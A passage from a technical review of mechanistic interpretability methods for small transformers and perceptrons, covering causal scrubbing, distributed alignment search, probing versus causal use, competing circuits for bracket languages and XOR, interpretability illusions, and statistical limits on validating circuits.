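On the researchers' scale, this constant guess recovers 87% of the loss. It scores far above hypothesis G and is hard to distinguish from the three versions that scored 88%, whose losses have standard errors of about 0.04. Only hypothesis B is clearly better. If the constant guess counted as 0%, hypothesis B would score just under 50%, A about 9%, and G well below zero.

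Members of the team later acknowledged in a comment that their most detailed hypothesis does worse than a constant model, and said they probably should have included the comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful. The swaps leave the network as confident as before, so its errors add a lot to the loss, and they expected rescaling its output to make it much better than a constant model. Another commenter objected that others shouldn't be expected to care about such numbers without extensive justification.

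The accuracy figures partly support the team. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time, and the network under hypothesis G was right 82% of the time. If it kept the same answers but gave each one a confidence of 82%, its loss would be 0.47. A constant guess has a loss of 0.57, so the hypothesis captures something. But the improvement is only about 18%, which gives a very different impression from 72%. A rescaling that also used the differences in the network's confidence might do better.

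The researchers' doubts grew after publication. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post, one of them wrote that it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right, but a lower score left it unclear whether the explanation was mostly right or nearly useless. The proposed remedy was to judge explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

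Buck Shlegeris, another member of the team, still thought the score was by far the most reasonable one available. But he wrote in a later review that the poor results had helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability, and that he doubted anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network that wasn't a toy. Someone pointed out in reply that the method had worked better on small networks, where an explanation of how a network did modular arithmetic held up quite well.

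### Learning where the network stores a variable

Causal scrubbing requires the researcher to specify which component carries each feature. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the same limitation in earlier interchange experiments, where researchers who test the wrong locations may miss a structure that the network has. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the location instead.

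The variable need not sit in a single neuron. Suppose two neurons hold V + W and V − W, where V and W are each 1 or −1, and we want to swap only V:

| | V | W | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Source | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Base with the source's V | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Copying neuron 1 from the source changes W as well as V, and copying neuron 2 changes nothing. But V does have a direction of its own, along which both neurons rise together. For a direction u of length one, DAS computes

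new activation = base + (u · source − u · base) u

With u = (1, 1)/√2, this gives (2, 0) − (2, 2) = (0, −2), the value needed in the last row. DAS starts from a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network's answers after each swap match the interpretation's predictions as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed. DAS can also use several directions for one variable. Because it searches for agreement, it may find a match that misrepresents the computation, a problem discussed in the next section.

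### Adding one to a binary number

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?* (2026), used DAS to test a program written before training. The task is to read a binary number and write the next one. In a version of RASP limited to true and false values, the program computes three variables for each output bit:

- the copied bit, from the same place in the input
- the carry, which is 1 if all the bits to its right are 1
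- the output, which is the copied bit xor the carry

For the input 1011, the steps are:

| | First bit | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

They trained two-layer transformers on numbers of 8 to 24 bits, with five random seeds for each length. All of them learned to get every test answer right. DAS then looked for each variable along one direction at each of four places in the network. With 16 bits, the interchange accuracies were:

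| Place | Copied bit | Carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first attention layer | **0.98** | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After first MLP | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.59 |
| After second attention layer | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After second MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.97** |

Each variable scored highest where the program predicts, with attention copying the bit, the first MLP producing the carry and the second MLP combining them. The best scores were 0.95 or above for all lengths, compared with 0.5 for chance. On an untrained network, DAS scored about 0.50, so the search can't produce high scores from just any set of activations.

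The scores also rose when expected, in the steps leading up to generalisation. The 16-bit network had memorised its training examples by step 1,800 but did not generalise until about step 18,600. Interchange accuracy climbed from near chance to over 0.95 between steps 12,500 and 18,600, first for the copied bit, then for the carry and finally for the output.

Lu and colleagues found further support by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a few features at a time. Its training used no information about the three variables, but for each variable it learned a feature pointing in nearly the same direction as the one DAS found, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.91.

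The three scores are not equally informative. The second MLP is the last component before the unembedding, so any network that solves the task has to hold the answer there in some form. The carry is a better test because it never appears in the output by itself. But the carry into the first of 16 bits is 1 for only two of the 65,536 possible inputs. Each swap at that position pairs an input that has the carry with one that doesn't, so every swap uses one of those two inputs.

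Despite the low score for the carry after the first attention layer, the information needed to compute it was presumably already there, in a form that no single direction could capture. An MLP works on one position at a time, so if the first MLP computes the carry, attention must already have moved information about the other bits to that position.

As a control, Lu and colleagues replaced xor with "and" in the interpretation. The score for the output fell to 0.52, as it should, but the scores for the copied bit and the carry stayed at 0.98 and 0.96. They say this is because only the rule for the output had changed. But interchange accuracy compares final answers, and "and" gives the same answer as xor for only one of the four combinations of bit and carry, so all three scores should have fallen. Perhaps this control used a different scoring rule for the copied bit and the carry.

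### Decoding a variable does not show that the network uses it

Researchers usually look for a variable with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict the variable from the activations. Suppose a network keeps two copies of a bit and its later layers read only one of them. A probe on the unused copy would be right every time, even though erasing that copy would not affect the network's output.

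Lu and colleagues' probes decoded all three binary variables with at least 97% accuracy. But when the researchers swapped activations along the probes' directions instead of those from DAS, interchange accuracy was only 0.68 to 0.82. The probes' directions correlated with the variables but were not quite the ones the rest of the network uses.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) focus on this distinction in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on Dyck languages with 20 to 40 types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one still open, which they call the stack top. They compared the stack top with the nesting depth and with the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

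They measured success by accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets. They removed depth and distance by deleting the directions the probes had found. To remove the stack top, they blocked the second layer's attention from the closing position to the matching opening bracket.

| Variable | Evidence that it can be decoded | Effect of removing it on accuracy |
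|---|---|---|
| Depth | Correlation of 0.67 with the probe | No drop on the harder languages |
| Distance | Correlation of 0.35 with the probe | No drop with two directions removed; 1.5 points with eight |
| Stack top | 98% or more of the head's attention | Drop of 97 points |

Blocking a random attention link instead caused a drop of 1.4 points. A patching experiment pointed to the same layer. The researchers changed an opening bracket's type so that the network closed it wrongly, then restored activations from the original run at the closing position. Restoring them after the second attention layer fully repaired the output, but Sharma and colleagues point out that this was guaranteed, because everything after that layer depends only on the restored vector. The informative result is that restoring activations before that layer had no effect.

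The network clearly relies on attention to the stack top, but the evidence that it doesn't use depth and distance is weaker. Distance was barely decodable to begin with, since the probe's predictions were less accurate than always predicting the average. Removing more directions did lower performance, by 32 points on average for 16 directions, but removing 16 random directions lowered it by 63.

The accuracy measure also favours the stack top. It measures only whether the network closes a bracket with the right type, which depends only on the stack top. Depth determines whether another bracket may open before the nesting limit. A network could use depth for that purpose and still show no drop in accuracy on this measure.

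The probes read the final residual stream, after both attention layers. If Sharma and colleagues also deleted the directions there, the deletion could not affect any earlier step that used depth or distance. In a separate experiment, they deleted the corresponding components from the queries and keys of the second attention layer. With 8 directions removed, the share of attention on the stack top fell by 0.78. They conclude that these directions probably help the head find the right bracket, which qualifies their claim that the network can do without them.

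*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result for depth. The strings interleave several independent bracket types, and a one-layer network predicts which symbols may come next. Singh trained a probe to read the depth of one bracket type, then removed the probe's main direction from the final activations. The share of strings for which the network got every prediction right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

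The difference probably comes from the task. In Singh's languages, a closing bracket may appear exactly when the depth for its type is above zero, so the final activations must encode at least whether that depth is above zero. Removing depth information from them therefore nearly removes the answer. The score is also strict, like match accuracy, because one wrong prediction fails the whole string. Singh passed the altered activations to the output layer without rerunning the transformer, so the experiment shows that the output layer needs the depth direction, but it doesn't show how the network computes depth.

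## When several circuits fit the same network

Sharma and colleagues' bracket networks close a bracket by attending to the opening bracket that matches it, while Huang and colleagues' depth-four program attends equally to everything. Both accounts can be right, because they describe different networks trained on different versions of the task. It is more troubling when two accounts describe the same network and both pass the tests. Three questions are easy to confuse here:

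- Do different networks solve the same task in different ways?
- Does one network contain several circuits that each reproduce its behaviour?
- Does one circuit allow several interpretations?

If one network contains several adequate circuits, or one circuit allows several interpretations, a researcher who finds one that passes the tests can't conclude that it is the right one. Differences between networks don't by themselves create this problem, because each network may still have a single correct description.

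### Matched brackets must cancel

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) study two-layer transformers on Dyck languages with several bracket types and a limit on depth. They prove that many second-layer attention patterns work as well as the expected one, stack-like attention, in which a head attends to the most recent bracket still open. Earlier papers had reported stack-like attention in trained networks and shown how a transformer could use it.

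They assume that the first layer has worked out each bracket's type and depth and passes on nothing else. Write e(x) for its output at bracket x. When the current symbol is a closing bracket c, the second-layer head gives x the score

s(x, c) = e(x)ᵀ Kᵀ Q e(c)

The balance condition is

(e(open) − e(close))ᵀ Kᵀ Q (e(c₁) − e(c₂)) = 0

for every matching pair *open* and *close*, and for any two closing brackets c₁ and c₂ that leave at least one bracket open. In words, the gap between the scores of the two brackets in a pair must be the same at every such closing bracket.

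The condition follows from a simpler requirement. A matched pair has no bearing on which bracket must close next, so its two contributions to the head's output have to cancel:

exp(s(open, c)) v(open) + exp(s(close, c)) v(close) = 0

Here v(x) is the value that the head carries over from x, with its mean subtracted. The softmax total drops out because layer normalisation rescales the head's output immediately in these networks. Solving for v(close) gives

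v(close) = −exp(s(open, c) − s(close, c)) × v(open)

The values on both sides don't depend on c, so the gap in the exponent can't depend on it either.

To show that the contributions must cancel, Wen and colleagues use an argument like the pumping lemma, a standard result about repeating part of a string in a regular language. Compare the prefixes ([] and [[]. The next closing bracket must be ) for the first and ] for the second. Now insert β more copies of [] at the end of each. Every copy adds the same vector w to the head's sum, so the sums become

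p + βw and q + βw

where p and q come from the original prefixes. Layer normalisation keeps only the direction of each sum. If w isn't zero, both directions approach that of w as β grows, and the network loses track of which bracket is still open. With a w of length 0.1, for example, a thousand pairs add 100, which would swamp a difference of 1 between p and q. A network that predicts optimally at every length must therefore have w = 0. For strings of limited length N, Wen and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which a pair may leave a small remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

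Conversely, they prove that if the first layer's outputs are linearly independent and the attention satisfies the condition, suitable values and a large enough MLP can complete an optimal network.

### Uniform attention can parse brackets

Uniform attention satisfies the condition trivially. If every score is zero, every gap is zero too, and the head only needs v(close) = −v(open). Suppose the values for a round bracket at depth one point along a direction r, and those for a square bracket at depth two along s:

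| Prefix | Contributions | Sum | Next closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | r | r | ) |
| ([ | r, s | r + s | ] |
| ([] | r, s, −s | r | ) |

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention and no position embeddings can generate a bounded Dyck language at any length, as long as the string has a start marker. Without the marker, a prefix and the same prefix written twice would give identical averages. The attention sum lists the brackets still open, and the MLP has to pick the deepest. Networks they trained with attention fixed to be uniform exceeded 99% accuracy.

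Wen and colleagues tested whether networks with unconstrained attention would still learn the stack-like pattern. They trained two-layer, one-head networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a depth limit of four. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but their attention was not typically stack-like. It varied with the random seed, the position encoding and the learning rate.

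They measured the variation on one prefix by taking the squared difference between the attention tables of two networks, averaged over 40 seeds:

| Networks | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Ordinary, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to give type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention tables | 2.85 |

The ordinary networks' attention patterns differ from one another almost as much as random tables do. Training can also produce the stack-like pattern, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' networks. Those networks had 20 to 40 bracket types, which may matter. The construction in Wen and colleagues' proof uses a separate direction for each combination of type and depth, so it needs eight directions for two types and four levels, and many more for 40 types.

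The untidy networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, but this doesn't necessarily mean that learning the language properly requires stack-like attention. Wen and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the predictions when a nested, fully closed block is placed before the string. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings, and balance doesn't require stack-like attention.

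### What a single head can and cannot show

A flat attention pattern is therefore poor evidence that a head does nothing useful, since the head may be doing most of the parsing. A tidy pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to repeat the input bracket at each position. This task needs no attention, because the residual stream already carries each symbol to the output at its own position, yet some heads attended neatly to closing brackets.

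Interpreting a single weight matrix can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues prove that, for any one matrix chosen in advance, a sufficiently large random transformer has, with high probability, two pruned versions that are identical in that matrix but compute different functions.

None of this rules out understanding a whole circuit, as Wen and colleagues say. In the example with r and s, a researcher would learn nothing from the attention table alone, but could work out the method from the values and the MLP together. They could also test for it by inserting a matched pair and checking whether the head's normalised output changes. The theorem is about the range of networks that can solve the task, while any particular network has only one set of weights.

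### Eighty-five circuits for XOR

Méloux and colleagues looked for competing explanations of a single network. They used multilayer perceptrons small enough for a computer to enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computes XOR perfectly.

The researchers searched for circuits first. They tested each possible subgraph by deleting everything outside it and running what was left, and found 85 circuits that made no errors. For each circuit, they then assigned logic gates to the neurons, layer by layer, and kept the assignments that were consistent in the sense defined earlier. They found an average of 535.8 consistent assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

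A simple case shows how one neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activation is x1 + x2:

| Input | Activation | "On" above 0.5 | "On" above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. If a circuit has two such neurons, either can be the OR and the other the AND. Both assignments explain the output the same way, as XOR being OR without AND, but they differ in which neuron computes which function.

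Méloux and colleagues took two candidate formulas for xor and searched for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate values. After discarding placements that a broader one already covered, they found 159 with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including at least one for each formula. So neither the algorithm nor its location was unique, even under a test that intervenes on the network.

Wang and colleagues' tests for completeness and minimality would probably eliminate some of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in two places as two incompatible explanations, although some of these repeats may reflect real duplication in the network. The two formulas with perfect scores are harder to dismiss.

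Across networks trained on various logic gates, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing, and the circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the larger circuits. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

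### From tiny perceptrons to transformers

These networks have no attention and only four noiseless inputs, so the counts don't carry over to transformers. The definitions of circuit error, consistency and interchange accuracy apply to any architecture, but they don't guarantee a unique explanation. A transformer trained on a formal language has more components, which should allow more explanations. However, the same weights have to handle many different strings, which may rule some out, as training on several gates did.

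Méloux and colleagues tried one larger network, a perceptron that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last part, which has layers of only three neurons, contained 3,209 circuits that worked on the values it received. Any working circuit for the first part could connect to any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuits of this kind or at least 3,209.

Transformers give more direct evidence that one network can contain several circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small repeatedly for the same task and got differing circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured how common alternative circuits are in language models at the level of neurons. They were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If the same holds for formal languages, alternative circuits should be more common on strings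 near the limits of what the network has learned.

### An alignment map that does the computing

A flexible enough alignment map can give a wrong interpretation an interchange accuracy of 100%.

Take the network from earlier that computes x1 xor (x2 xor x3), and the wrong interpretation that says it computes x1 xor x2 first. Swapping the node for x2 xor x3 gave an interchange accuracy of 50%. Now suppose the map may use everything in the layer, which holds two numbers:

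a = x1
b = (x2 xor x3) + 0.001 × x2

Later layers round b to 0 or 1, so the trace of x2 never affects the answer. But the trace gives each of the eight inputs a different pair (a, b), so a map can recover all three bits. The map can translate a and b into three values: x1 xor x2, x2 and x3. To make a swap, it replaces the first value with the source's value and translates the result back into a and b.

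With the base 011 and the source 000, x1 xor x2 changes from 1 to 0, while x2 and x3 stay at 1. The only input with these values is 111, so the map inserts the activations for 111 and the network outputs 1. The interpretation predicts 0 xor 1, which is also 1. The same procedure succeeds for all 64 pairs, even though the network never computes x1 xor x2. The map computes it from information that the rest of the network ignores.

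Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version. If the map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
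- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The swaps are ordinary interchange interventions.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues so trained three kinds of map: one that picks out single neurons, one that rotates the activations, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, and one that passes the activations through an invertible neural network.

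On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations scored much lower in the third layer of a small perceptron than in the earlier ones, while neural maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The rotation scores alone might suggest that the third layer no longer holds the separate comparisons. However, neural maps also scored over 80% on a perceptron with random weights.

The results were more extreme on language models, which had to complete a sentence with the right name. The interpretation had one variable, the order in which the names appeared. Neural maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Untrained models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the maps must have supplied much of the computation. As the largest model learned the task, the results for rotations followed its performance more closely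 than those for neural maps did.

An algorithm that copied the first object did not fit the perceptron in practice, scoring about 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the neural map. Interchange accuracy was also low when the names in the test sentences differed from those used to train the map, which suggests that the map had learned about particular names.

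Testing a map on new inputs is therefore a useful check, and formal languages supply as many new strings as needed. The check isn't sufficient, though, because the map in the parity example works on every possible input. An untrained network is also a useful control, as in Lu and colleagues' test of DAS.

### A direction the network does not use

Restricting the map to a single direction doesn't remove the problem entirely. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. The network copies its input x to the output:

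h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The signal goes through h3. Nothing reads h1, and h2 never changes, although it would affect the output if it did. Now swap activations along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, using the DAS formula with u = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
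| Base with the source's h1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's value along u | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap has exactly the effect we would expect if u stored x. It works because the difference in h1 pushes h2 to a value it never takes in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which the swap activates a dormant pathway instead of changing a variable the network uses.

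Replacing h1 and h2 together exposes the illusion, because the output stays at 1. Ablating u wouldn't expose it, because removing the part of the activations along u leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) for the base and the output falls to 0, which makes the direction look necessary.

The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the sentence. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that MLP in the task. They then measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that the preference disappears on average:

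| Activations swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The MLP direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A direction inside the MLP appears to have a far larger effect than the whole MLP, which is suspicious. Removing the part of the direction that has no influence by itself also eliminates most of the effect. Such parts can exist because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction in the residual stream genuine, based on further experiments and what Wang and colleagues already knew about the circuit.

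Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, but credit the original paper with moving the field forward.

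The three-unit network partly supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate its hidden layer so that u becomes the ordinary signal path and the other two directions become the disconnected and dormant ones. Choosing h3 over u therefore depends on treating the individual units as special. The GPT-2 case is different because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. The comparison with the whole MLP doesn't depend on choosing a direction inside it, and it remains good evidence that the network doesn't normally store this information in the MLP.

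### Accepting more than one explanation

Perhaps a network doesn't need a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They read part of Wu and colleagues' reply this way, since a direction found with DAS can be useful for changing a model's answers even if the model normally produces them another way. They also point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

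The drawback is that the researcher must give up the claim to have found the network's algorithm and must specify which predictions matter. Rival explanations of a network may also agree only on the inputs tested so far, as Drori's pronoun circuits did. With a formal language, researchers can search for strings or swaps on which the explanations disagree, then run the network on them. Two explanations that still agree after this search may be interchangeable for most purposes.

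### Restricting the map or preferring the simplest account

Sutter and colleagues suggest limiting the map to linear functions when there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. This excludes the map in the parity example, which has to compute an xor. But it also excludes variables that the network stores non-linearly, so a low score could mean either that a variable is missing or that it is stored in an unexpected form. Even a linear map can pick out a direction that the network doesn't use, as Makelov and colleagues' example shows.

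The restriction is an assumption about the network, and researchers often leave it unstated. *Position* (2026) argues that papers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. One assumption it lists for swapping activations is that the swap doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers see what to check, but it doesn't establish whether the assumption is true.

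Researchers could also choose by simplicity, preferring the circuit with the fewest edges, or the map with the fewest layers that still reaches a high score. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough. In their experiments, sparsity didn't single out one explanation, and they ask why one extra node should disqualify a completely different one. Training also doesn't guarantee that a network uses the simplest method. Wang and colleagues' naive circuit, for example, was smaller than their full one but left out the backup heads. For maps, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

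### Comparing the networks that fit

Sun and Toneva compare interpretations by the networks that implement them. Two interpretations count as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This would merge accounts that differ only in wording. It also suggests a way to ask whether two networks share an interpretation before anyone has written it down:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same.
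2. Record the hidden activations of the networks and their variants.
3. Check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where closeness means how well a linear function can translate one set into the other.

Repeating this comparison gives a score called congruity. The score is 0 if a network's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means the comparison doesn't distinguish the networks.

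Sun and Toneva tested the congruity score on transformers built from RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Each program had 100 variants with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score distinguished networks whose answers were almost always the same.

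They also applied it to completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

Two networks that score highly under this method probably work alike, but the score doesn't show how either of them works. A researcher also needs a circuit to make variants of an ordinary network, and if several circuits are adequate, starting from one of them may leave the wrong components unchanged. The comparison relies on linear similarity, which is another assumption about how networks store information. The method also doesn't resolve every conflict between interpretations. Two can both fit the network being studied and still count as different because another network fits only one of them.

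## How far the match extends: sampled strings, untested strings and proofs

A circuit may match its network on every string tested and still differ on others. Most of the scores in earlier sections come from samples of a few hundred or a few thousand strings, while the number of possible bracket strings doubles with every bracket added. The differences that a perfect score rules out depend on how the researcher chose the strings. A proof can cover untested inputs as well. So far, though, researchers have done this only for small or specially modified networks, and the claim they prove is often narrower than "the circuit matches the network".

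### A circuit that rejects everything

With one type of bracket there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, strings of length 40. About 6.6 billion of them (0.6%) are balanced, so a circuit that rejects every string agrees with a perfect recogniser on 99.4% of them. If brackets may nest at most four deep, only 0.05% of the strings are valid, and the same useless circuit agrees on 99.95%. The loss-recovered metric had a similar weakness, since a constant guess could score 87%.

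Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on n random strings and finds no disagreement with the network. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 2,000 strings the bound is about 0.15%. A circuit could be wrong on a quarter of all balanced strings of length 40 and still stay within this bound. With the depth limit, even a circuit that rejects every string stays within it, and has about a 35% chance of producing no disagreements on the 2,000 strings.

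The bound applies only to strings drawn in the same way as the tested sample, and only if the researcher chose the circuit before drawing that sample. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, searched a network of GPT-2's size for a circuit that chooses between a square and a curly closing bracket. One circuit made no errors on the 256 prompts used to select it, but nine errors (3.5%) on 256 fresh prompts. The formula would put its error rate below 1.2% based on the first set, but it doesn't apply there because the search had picked the circuit for fitting those prompts. A second circuit, selected on 512 prompts, made one error on 256 new ones. A third made none on 512 new prompts, but it kept all 144 of the network's attention heads.

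Repeated strings also make a sample look larger than it is. A pilot dataset in the same work had 128 prompts, but only 16 were distinct, each appearing eight times. Finding no errors on 16 distinct prompts rules out error rates above 17%, whereas finding none on 128 would rule out rates above about 2.3%.

### Strings chosen to expose a difference

Rare kinds of string need to be sampled separately. The table compares two bad circuits with a perfect recogniser of balanced strings, again at length 40. One circuit rejects every string, and the other accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

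| Strings tested | Rejects everything | Checks only the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.4% | 88.1% |
| Balanced | 0% | 100% |
| Balanced, then one bracket flipped | 100% | 100% |
| Equal counts, wrong order | 100% | 0% |

On random strings, the circuit that does nothing scores higher than the one that performs only half the task. Scoring each kind of string separately shows what is wrong with both. Each kind also gets its own bound. If a test of 2,000 balanced strings finds no disagreements, the researcher can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate among balanced strings is at most 0.15%. To be 95% confident in all four bounds at once, the researcher would have to raise each to about 0.22%.

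The last row is adversarial, since it contains exactly the strings that a counting circuit gets wrong. A researcher who can't guess the likely mistake can search for it, for example by changing one bracket at a time and always choosing the change that brings the circuit closest to reversing its answer. Any disagreement found is real, but the share of disagreements isn't an error rate, because the search deliberately looks for them.

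A single average over lengths up to 150 can hide a failure on the longest strings, so the score should also be broken down by length. The networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled have a learned vector for each position up to a fixed maximum, so the comparison is only possible up to that length. Their program for brackets nested four deep doesn't use positions, so it could run on 10,000 brackets, but the network has no output for a string that long.

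### The invalid prefix abba

The depth-four program decides whether a string may end by comparing only the shares of a ("open") and b ("close"). It therefore allows the invalid strings ba and abba to end, as well as the valid string aabb.

Scores on valid prefixes can't tell us whether the network does the same. Every non-empty valid prefix with equal shares ends in b, since the last step back to depth zero has to be a closing bracket. Consider two rules:

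- The string may end if the shares are equal.
- The string may end if the shares are equal and the latest symbol isn't a.

The two rules agree on every valid prefix but disagree on abba. If the network followed the second rule, pruning on valid strings could remove its check of the latest symbol without lowering match accuracy. Training also did not constrain what the MLP does on the prefix abb, because abb contains more b's than a's, which never happens in a valid prefix.

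Running the network on abba would settle that case. Running it on all 2,046 prefixes of one to ten brackets would take little longer, and only 363 of them are valid for depth four. The researcher would then have to say which prefixes the interpretation covers. If it covers only valid ones, a disagreement on abba is not an error. Huang and colleagues write that their programs "apply to the full input space". That is true in the sense that a program can run on any string, but the evidence that this program matches its network comes from valid strings.

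### Scoring the network's mistakes

On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, the depth-four network got 98.3% right. Suppose a researcher compares two programs with it on 1,000 such strings (the figures for the second program are invented):

| Program | Agrees where network is right (983) | Agrees where network is wrong (17) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the language perfectly | 983 | 0 | 98.3% |
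| Shares a weakness with the network | 970 | 13 | 98.3% |

The overall scores are the same, but the second program predicted 13 mistakes that the definition of the language gives no reason to expect. This is much better evidence about how the network works. Seventeen mistakes are too few for a precise score, but a computer can label as many bracket strings as needed, and about 12,000 would yield around 200 mistakes.

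Rai, Miller and colleagues (*Failure by Interference*, 2025) give a reason why a circuit that is always right can misdescribe a network that makes mistakes. They studied how seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, finish lines of code such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three closing brackets. The models have a separate symbol for each number of closing brackets from one to four, so each answer is one prediction. All seven models were always right when one or two brackets were needed. Most did badly when three or four were needed, and the four GPT-2 models never got the four-bracket lines right.

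Rai and colleagues multiplied each attention head's output by the unembedding matrix and checked which of the four answers it favoured, to see what the head contributes. They did the same for individual MLP neurons. In CodeLlama-7b, 34 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70% accurate on at least one of the four tasks, and 27 of those reached 70% on only one. These 27 may not be counting brackets, because a head that always favours three brackets scores 100% on the task where three is the answer. But one head was almost always right on all four tasks, while the full model averaged 96%.

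A study of bracket errors in language models concludes that reliable and unreliable components work in parallel, and that errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening the ten attention heads ranked most reliable raised accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. The model therefore had components that could produce the right answer, but at their normal strength they didn't determine the output.

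Ablation searches that reward correct answers tend to drop unreliable heads. For GPT-2 XL, such a search could produce a circuit that closes four brackets perfectly, even though the model never does. An accurate account has to include the unreliable components and their strength relative to the reliable ones.

The evidence for this explanation is limited because the prompts for each task differ only in the number they contain, and the analysis covers only direct contributions to the logits. Strengthening good heads might also overcome errors that have another cause, so weakening the unreliable components would be a more direct test.

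### Using an interpretation to prove accuracy

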